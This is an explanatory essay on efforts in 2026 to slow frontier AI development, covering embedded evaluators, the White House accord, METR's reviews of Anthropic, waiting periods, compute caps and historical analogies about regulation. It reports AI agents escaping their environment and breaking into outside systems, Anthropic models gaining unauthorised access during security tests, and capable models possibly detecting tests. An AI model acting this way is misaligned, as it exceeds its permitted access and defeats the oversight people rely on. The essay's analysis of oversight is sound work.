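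The employees did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to do it together. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped to create common knowledge, so that everyone would know the others also saw a possible need to coordinate. This could help in an assurance game, where a firm is careful if it expects its rivals to be. But signing required little, so it is weak evidence of what any company would give up.

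### From the September essay to the November principles

During the summer, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its work on new models, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

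A few days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives a team of outsiders roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
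3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out long tasks, and researchers could have learned little about such behaviour from them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

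Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would accept embedded evaluators too, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

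President Trump preferred to leave the matter to the companies. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
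2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

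On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents. (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.)
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test these models.
3. Every frontier company has to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, without human intervention or understanding.
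5. Government and industry pace the frontier more generally, for example by holding back models whose capabilities have outgrown the safeguards.

He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

As first steps, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

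### What is law, and what is only a promise?

By early December 2026, none of the year's plans to pace AI development had become American law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents. Neither law limits how fast a company may improve its models. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, which Congress had not enacted by July.

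The table divides each approach into the three parts that any steering mechanism needs.

| Approach | Sensor | Standard | Actuator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company's own tests | Thresholds that the company writes | Managers who can hold back a model | A promise, though some laws require companies to publish one |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with inside access | No agreed level of acceptable risk | None: they can report but not stop a model | Anthropic has begun, and OpenAI has promised to follow |
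| White House accord | Internal checks and an outside auditor | Whether the company's controls work as intended | A committee of the company's board | A promise by six companies |
| Incident reporting | The company's search of its own records | A legal definition of a serious incident | Penalties for failing to report | Law in California and the EU |
| Waiting period | Records of how the company uses each model | 14 days, or 60 to 90 | The company, or an agency | Anthropic has promised 14 days, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 for everyone |
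| Limit on computing power | Counts of chips and their use | A maximum amount of computation | A regulator | Proposed |
| International agreement | Inspections and tracking of chips | A limit that all parties share | Each government, under pressure from the others | Proposed |
| Ban on superintelligent AI | Government inspectors | No such system, and none with the listed warning traits | Legal penalties | A bill in Congress |

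A *company safety framework* specifies which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the model would then need. It has all three parts, but one company controls them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Revising a threshold can be sensible, and the governments behind the ozone treaty did it repeatedly. But those governments had to persuade one another, using reports from independent scientists, whereas a company can revise its own framework alone.

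Some frameworks also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly and judged that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise overall risk. Anthropic's October 2024 version contained a similar clause. The reasoning is that one company's caution prevents little harm if a rival is already causing the same danger. But if every framework contains such a clause, one careless company can weaken them all through reinforcing feedback, because each company that relaxes its rules gives the next one grounds to do the same.

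The accord has a weaker standard. Its auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass with feeble controls that do. The inspectors at Shell's Moerdijk plant made a similar mistake when they mainly checked that the right written procedures existed. The accord's actuator, a committee of the board, also depends on directors' willingness to overrule managers. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems.

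Incident reporting works only if a company finds its own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 records found three of them. The fourth happened in January, but the company didn't discover it until August, when it was collecting files for METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, and noticed that the search had missed some records.

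Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million for closer inspection, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed them and found nothing else as serious. The wider search makes a large undiscovered incident less likely. However, a model may share blind spots with the models it is checking, and no human team could read so many records. The seven-month gap also shows how long a correction can take even when a company is trying to disclose its mistakes.

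### How well can outsiders measure the danger?

The best evidence on ways of detecting danger from AI comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment.

The METR reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

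A low reading from such a sensor is only slightly reassuring, because it could mean that the sensor isn't working, just as a smoke alarm may be silent because its battery is dead. If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't yet do, they will become less safe as they improve, and the sensor might not detect the change.

The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Jurkovic's team did not yet have the access Amodei had promised in September.

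METR had much better access for a second investigation, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that over 11 weeks METR's staff studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

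The estimate of the acceleration is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the tests. Work that used to take a year would take about 11 months at the lower figure and just over four at the higher. Including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. A regulator might reasonably do nothing if the acceleration is 1.1 times but intervene urgently if it is 2.9.

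METR had better access, but the public evidence did not improve, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Publishing secrets about faster training would indeed intensify the race that pacing is meant to slow, but the removal means readers must trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the reasons for them.

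Anthropic's own account had the same problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's public report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have found it more reassuring than the full version.

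METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The measurements were therefore too imprecise to settle whether the models had crossed it, even for people with extensive inside access. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

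Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic at all, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR acknowledges the social ties and says it works from a research centre that also houses some AI company staff. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

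Gyges is right that METR has no authority to make a company stop, though it can embarrass one, which has some value. But METR's record counts against the idea that it simply approves what Anthropic tells it. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's involvement also led indirectly to the discovery of the fourth incident.

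China could not stop outsiders from monitoring its compliance with the ozone treaty, because scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect CFC-11 from its factories. Outsiders cannot similarly monitor an AI model that a company uses only on its own computers unless the company consents or a law requires access.

### The missing standard

Even perfectly accurate measurements need a standard to compare them with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to verify safety claims before anyone knows how to state them. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

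Evaluators of AI have to make judgements that other experts may reasonably reject, whereas auditors of company accounts can apply rules worked out over many decades. This matters most for Amodei's proposal to let governments block dangerous models. He wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) supports giving governments this power but thinks that disputed judgements are unavoidable at present. He still prefers such judgements to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

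### How a waiting period would work

A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty, because people agree on how to count days. Amodei's proposed law would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models during that model's first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

Suppose each new model halves the time needed to develop the next, and development stops completely during the wait. The table starts with the second model, which takes 80 days to develop.

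| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 80 days | 94 days | 155 days |
| Third | 40 | 54 | 115 |
| Fourth | 20 | 34 | 95 |
| Fifth | 10 | 24 | 85 |
| Sixth | 5 | 19 | 80 |
| All five | 155 | 225 | 530 |

A fixed wait has little effect while development is slow, but becomes the main constraint once development is fast. Without a wait, development times in this example keep shrinking towards zero. With a 14-day wait, a company can produce at most 26 models a year, and with a 75-day wait, fewer than five. The wait therefore weakens the reinforcing feedback, which Meadows ranked as a more effective intervention than strengthening a correction. It also gives evaluators a minimum time to study each model, which helps because a correction can fail if its delay is too long for the speed of growth.

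Real companies would keep working with their older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter. The AI Futures Project estimated it with a model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days after each improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days after each improvement | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

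The estimates are medians from wide ranges and assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland considers the 14-day wait worthwhile, partly as practice. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that even if people had six more generations of models before losing control, delaying each by 14 days would add only 84 days. He rejects the whole approach because Anthropic could instead stop building something it admits might be catastrophic.

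The rule would also need careful wording, or it could itself produce drift. A company could avoid ever having to wait by dividing one large improvement into many small ones, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The 14-day promise covers only research aimed at making models more capable, so a new model could start on safety work immediately. That is sensible, but the two kinds of research overlap. For example, a tool that finds faults in a model's reasoning may also help to train a more capable one. Evaluators would therefore need to see what the company's staff and agents were doing with each model, as well as the date training ended.

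### Limits on computing power

Computing power is one of the few things in AI that an outsider can count. A company that runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, carries out about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who knows the number and speed of the chips can calculate the most operations they could have performed in a given period, without examining the model. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a town.

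A fixed limit on the computation used to train AI models would become less effective as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years developers could train a model within the limit that would once have needed nine times as much computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, much as governments adjusted the ozone treaty, but every few months.

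The AI Futures Project favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Research requires experiments as well as ideas, so a cap would slow progress even if AI supplied all the ideas. Companies could still use their other chips to serve customers. Lifland prefers such caps to blocking models whose safety has fallen behind their capabilities. Inspectors can measure chips far more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. However, a cap would treat careful and careless research alike unless it exempted safety work, and inspectors would then have to tell the two apart.

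### Verifying an agreement between rival states

Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought the easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared such a limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

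Governments could verify limits on nuclear missiles by counting silos from satellites and sending inspectors to count the missiles. Data centres are also visible from above, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and a copy of a finished model fits on a few storage devices. An AI agreement would therefore probably need inspectors or tamper-resistant equipment inside data centres, and a way to track chips from the factory. Neither government has agreed to anything of this kind. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline would help the governments learn of incidents, but it would not set a standard for AI development or provide a way to correct departures from it.

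Lifland wants a much more ambitious deal. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow this. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

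This plan depends on how long safety research will take. A leading country might find the time without a treaty if a year or two is enough, as Amodei's argument suggests, but slowing down in one country can't be enough if the research takes a decade. No one can yet estimate well how long it will take, because no one knows what a solution would look like.

### Rules for populations of AI agents

Most of these proposals concern a single developer and its models, and would not prevent harm that emerges from interactions among many companies' agents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's control. Proposals for dealing with large numbers of such agents mostly fall into three groups.

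- *Identity.* In 2025 the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and his colleagues proposed tools that would tie an agent's actions to a person or company with legal responsibility for them. This would supply a sensor, since investigators could trace who had deployed an agent. Criminals could still run agents without such ties unless banks and websites refused to deal with them.
- *Liability.* Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI law. He says so in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, who agrees but thinks that liability can't do the job alone. If agents from five companies cause a loss together and none of the companies was careless, a rule based on fault may leave nobody to pay.
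- *Limits on transactions.* Suppose an agent may spend up to $1,000 a day without a person's approval. Someone with 500 agents could still spend $500,000, so the limit has to apply to the owner, and it works only if the agents' identities are known. Designers would also need to avoid the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before a halt.

### Slow down, pause or ban?

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the leading companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, none wants to slow down alone in case the others exploit it, and investors push them to keep going. AI shares fell in the week after the September calls for restraint. If the companies would slow down once assured that their rivals would too, their position is closer to an assurance game, and trustworthy evaluators might provide that assurance. Otherwise, they need a rule with penalties.

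Anthropic's choices suggest a mix of voluntary restraint and reliance on law. It accepted evaluators, a 14-day wait and a training delay without waiting for rivals to do the same, though it wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones. But it wants a law that binds everyone before it accepts the longer wait that its chief executive recommends.

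American officials object that slowing down would give China the lead. Curi and colleagues report that in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because, he said, China would not join it, and nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is a serious objection to a purely American pause, especially if the lead is short. It is weaker against a verified agreement, which would require China to slow down too. Bessent also can't know what China would accept in return for American restraint, and negotiation could help to test his assumption. Amodei replies that the United States can preserve its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and can use part of that lead to work on safety.

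Supporters of a ban want the law, rather than companies or evaluators, to control the pace of AI development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. In early December, according to *Newsweek*, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again urged a pause and a ban. The bill has not become law.

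A ban would bind every American company at once, removing the domestic part of the race, and regulators would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable. But it is hard to define which systems to ban. *Reason* objected that the listed traits would make today's AI illegal, whereas a narrower list might miss the system that mattered. A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue, and an agency strong enough to enforce it would concentrate power.

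Häggström wants companies to stop without waiting for a law or for one another. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on Moloch, has argued against it. A company that halted would end its own contribution to the danger, but it would slow the others only if the shock changed public opinion and law before competitors hired its staff and took over its customers.

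Amodei relies instead on what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that rivals almost always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this method but objects to the strategy behind it, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence others, which speeds up the whole field. He also considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

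Other critics suspect that the appeals for restraint serve the companies' own interests. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, points to a long history of technology companies publicly supporting one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026) lends this suspicion some support in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A leaked draft of a bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

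A proposal can be good even if it serves the interests of the company backing it. DuPont had commercial reasons to accept limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer because independent scientists could measure the gases and governments set the limits. AI companies still control most of the measurements and all of the limits on how fast they advance.

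## Why might steering fail or do harm of its own?

If a government took charge of measuring and limiting AI progress, it might still act too late, or set a bad limit because it knew too little. Its safeguards could cause new accidents, and it could end up serving the companies it was supposed to control. It might also need so much power to prevent a catastrophe that it could cause one itself.

### Collingridge's dilemma

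A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time people find out, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harm is well known, but whole cities depend on driving.

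Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he advised people to make decisions they could cheaply reverse, which usually means choosing small units, short building times and low fixed costs. Suppose a city can buy one large power station for $2 billion, or ten small ones for $230 million each, built one a year. The small stations cost $300 million more in total. But if the first reveals a dangerous design fault while workers are building the second, the city has risked only $460 million.

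Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much flexibility is worth spending money on. In 1908 people could not foresee the air pollution from petrol cars or estimate the cost of monitoring it. He recommends developing some easily reversible options but does not insist that every technology be reversible. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated people's ignorance, since the effects of electric cars were much easier to predict in 1990 than those of petrol cars had been in 1908.

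The best reply to Collingridge is the record of regulation since his book. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, because "disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". A new engine may work on a new principle and still give off pollutants that chemists understand. Regulators often lost the first arguments over such pollution but tended to win later ones, as the damage grew and engineers showed that cleaner machines were affordable.

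Nuclear power and aviation were easier to control, even though they were harder to understand in advance. They had few operators, and everyone feared an accident, so engineers could build in precautions from the start.

The article's optimism is also conditional, because catching up later works only if nature can withstand the damage in the meantime without collapsing. Control has been hardest when the harm came from an unknown mechanism, as with CFCs, or depended on how people would respond to the technology. Control is also difficult when one name covers many different activities, and the article's example is AI. A chatbot that leaks medical records does a familiar kind of harm, which regulators can probably deal with late. Gradual disempowerment would depend almost entirely on how people and institutions responded to AI, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to it much more strongly.

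### Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge

Even a regulator that acts at the right time may not know what to do. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this was the basic problem with central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for cargo. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and most of it is lost when officials turn it into statistics.

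Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know why tin is scarce, and nobody has to order them to change.

Hayek was arguing against planning a whole economy, which is much harder than limiting one dangerous product. He also accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. Prices carry information only about costs that somebody pays. The price of CFCs did not rise as they damaged the ozone layer, and foam makers could not see the damage from their factories, so scientists had to measure it.

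A regulator can also set a limit and let people who know more decide how to meet it. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and the government wants to halve the total. The first can cut its emissions for $10 a tonne, the second for $50. If each has to cut 50 tonnes, the total cost is $3,000. If the government instead gives each factory 50 permits and lets them trade, the first will cut all 100 tonnes and sell its permits to the second. The total cost is $1,000, and the government doesn't need to know which factory can cut more cheaply.

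This solution requires a government that can count the tonnes, and with AI, knowledge of the harm itself is often missing. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), who audits AI systems, describes a university's software agent that was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but had begun opening students' personal records. The university's engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, and August learned of it only because the university had chosen to hire her. She says most of the organisations she audits keep no records of such near misses.

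August wants developers to register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a legal deadline. She also wants independent auditors to inspect systems that companies are still testing. These rules would bring together some of the scattered knowledge, but they would not reveal problems that nobody on site had recognised.

### When safeguards cause failures

In August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed missiles under its wings. The pilots thought the missiles were not nuclear. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied near misses in America's nuclear forces, explains in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed somebody else would. Like Perrow, he thinks extra precautions complicate a system, and he adds that they make its operators overconfident.

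After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's 2004 paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that this could make the sites less secure. He identified three ways in which adding protection can backfire:

- *Common-mode errors.* One fault disables all the backups. During the Cold War, the American missile-warning headquarters had several supposedly independent lines to the bomber command. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor overheated and cut them off together. Bomber crews started their engines. A bomber already in the air near the warning radar in Greenland then reported that there had been no attack.
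- *Social shirking.* People take less care when they know that others are checking too. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that this helps to explain the crash of NASA's Genesis space capsule. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, apparently without noticing that some switches were upside down.
- *Overcompensation.* People who feel safer take more risks.

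Norman adds that conscientious workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their jobs. They prop open locked doors, for example, or write down passwords that are too long to remember.

Safeguards can also interfere with one another. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* gives the example of insulation that protects workers from hot pipes but hides cracks in them. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backups in the missile-warning system nearly started nuclear wars.

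These cases show that protection can backfire, but not that it usually does. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) found that Sagan's warning about shirking depends heavily on an assumed number. Sagan supposed that one guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and that each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under this assumption and three alternatives Bunn tried.

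| Guards | Each extra guard costs the others 15 points | Each costs them 15 per cent of their effectiveness | Each costs them 5 per cent | One guard is only 10 per cent effective, but each extra guard makes all of them 20 per cent better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
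| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

In the first column, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the whole force useless. In the last column, extra guards help a great deal, perhaps because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. Nobody had published data showing which column was closest to the truth. Bunn proposed finding out through the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to stage.

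In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Common-mode errors, such as a guard who secretly works for the attackers, made security worse as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and added to the damage. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left less margin for other faults. The simulation is weak evidence because Ghaffarzadegan built it from Sagan's hypotheses.

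People's responses often cancel only part of a benefit. When cars use less fuel per mile, for example, people drive more, which undoes up to a third of the saving, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Airliners rely on backups more than almost any other machine, and they have become steadily safer. Sagan's argument therefore supports choosing backups that fail for different reasons and testing them together. The bomber over Greenland was useful because its radio did not depend on the relay station in Colorado.

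A safeguard can also fail because someone sets out to beat it. In a deliberate case of Goodhart's law, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads, where the software had no test to recognise. Testing AI is harder, because a capable model may detect much subtler signs of a test.

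### Captured regulators

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this *regulatory capture*. It can happen without bribery, because people in an industry care intensely about its rules, while each member of the public cares a little about thousands of rules. Regulators also need technical knowledge, and the people who have it often work for the companies or hope to.

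The Boeing 737 MAX is a recent example. The American aviation authority had too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorised Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf. A flight-control system that relied on a single sensor passed these checks. It contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Capture can also affect the science regulators rely on. Robert Kehoe, the leading American authority on lead in the 1930s, worked for the company that made the lead additive for petrol. Genus and Stirling note that his findings came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

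Even when no single expert dominates, an industry can benefit politically from scientific uncertainty. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that if scientists think the safe catch is between 50 and 150 tonnes, fishers will press for 150, and officials will find it easier to agree than to ruin livelihoods over a danger that may not exist.

Public agencies can also capture their own oversight. After the 2007 bomber flight, the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* criticised the official reviews for "self-management and lack of independent oversight". The reviewers recommended putting the bombers back on a higher nuclear alert to improve safety, while the Federation thought the obvious remedy was to remove nuclear weapons from bomber bases. The Federation favours nuclear reductions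 anyway, but it could fairly complain that the people responsible for the mission had also judged it.

Capture is seldom complete, because an industry has to influence everyone who might object. China grounded the 737 MAX a day after the second crash, and Europe soon followed. The American regulator still considered the aircraft safe at that point, but grounded it a day after Europe did. In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson, whose career did not depend on the lead industry, showed that people carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural, and American regulators began to remove it from petrol in the 1970s. Several independent regulators and scientists are therefore better protection than one very powerful agency. However, they take longer to agree, and the correction for lead came about forty years after Kehoe's early work.

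### Can institutions stand outside technology?

Some critics of technology think steering would fail even without regulatory capture. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern societies judge almost everything by efficiency. He called the methods they choose this way *technique*, a term that covers management and propaganda as well as machines. Ellul concluded that the state could not steer technique from outside it, because the statistics, experts and administrative systems it would need are also technique.

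The American political theorist Langdon Winner developed a related idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their goals to suit the technology they already have. A case that Genus and Stirling take from Collingridge shows how this can work:

1. Planners fear power cuts, so they make a generous forecast of future demand for electricity.
2. They build enough large power stations to meet it.
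3. Customers adjust to plentiful electricity by using more of it.
4. Demand rises, which seems to confirm the forecast.

Building more power stations then looks safer than saving energy. An official who asks only how to supply enough electricity has already accepted a goal that favors building more of them. Similarly, an agency that came to depend on AI to inspect AI could find it hard to recommend using less AI.

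Historians and sociologists have found many cases that do not fit Ellul's picture. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed in 1984 that the modern bicycle was not the inevitable result of better engineering. The high-wheeled model suited athletic young men who liked speed and risk, but was dangerous for almost everyone else. Women and older riders wanted something safer, and their demands helped change the design. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that American telephone companies at first promoted the telephone for business and discouraged idle conversation. Customers chatted anyway, and by the 1920s the companies were advertising it as a way to keep in touch with friends.

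Both technologies were still fairly new at the time. The Netherlands is a harder test because the Dutch had already begun to rebuild their cities around the car. In 1971 traffic killed more than 3,000 people there, over 400 of them children. Parents and cyclists protested, fuel prices soared in 1973, and over the following decades local governments slowed traffic and built separate cycle paths. Most Dutch households still own a car, but the Dutch changed where cars could go and how fast, which Collingridge's own example might suggest was nearly impossible.

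Ellul's defenders could answer that traffic engineers planned the cycle paths, so the paths are themselves a product of technique. But if every successful act of control counts as more technique, no evidence could count against the theory. Winner's version is easier to defend because he didn't think control was impossible. He wanted citizens to debate important technologies as they debate laws, since both shape how people live.

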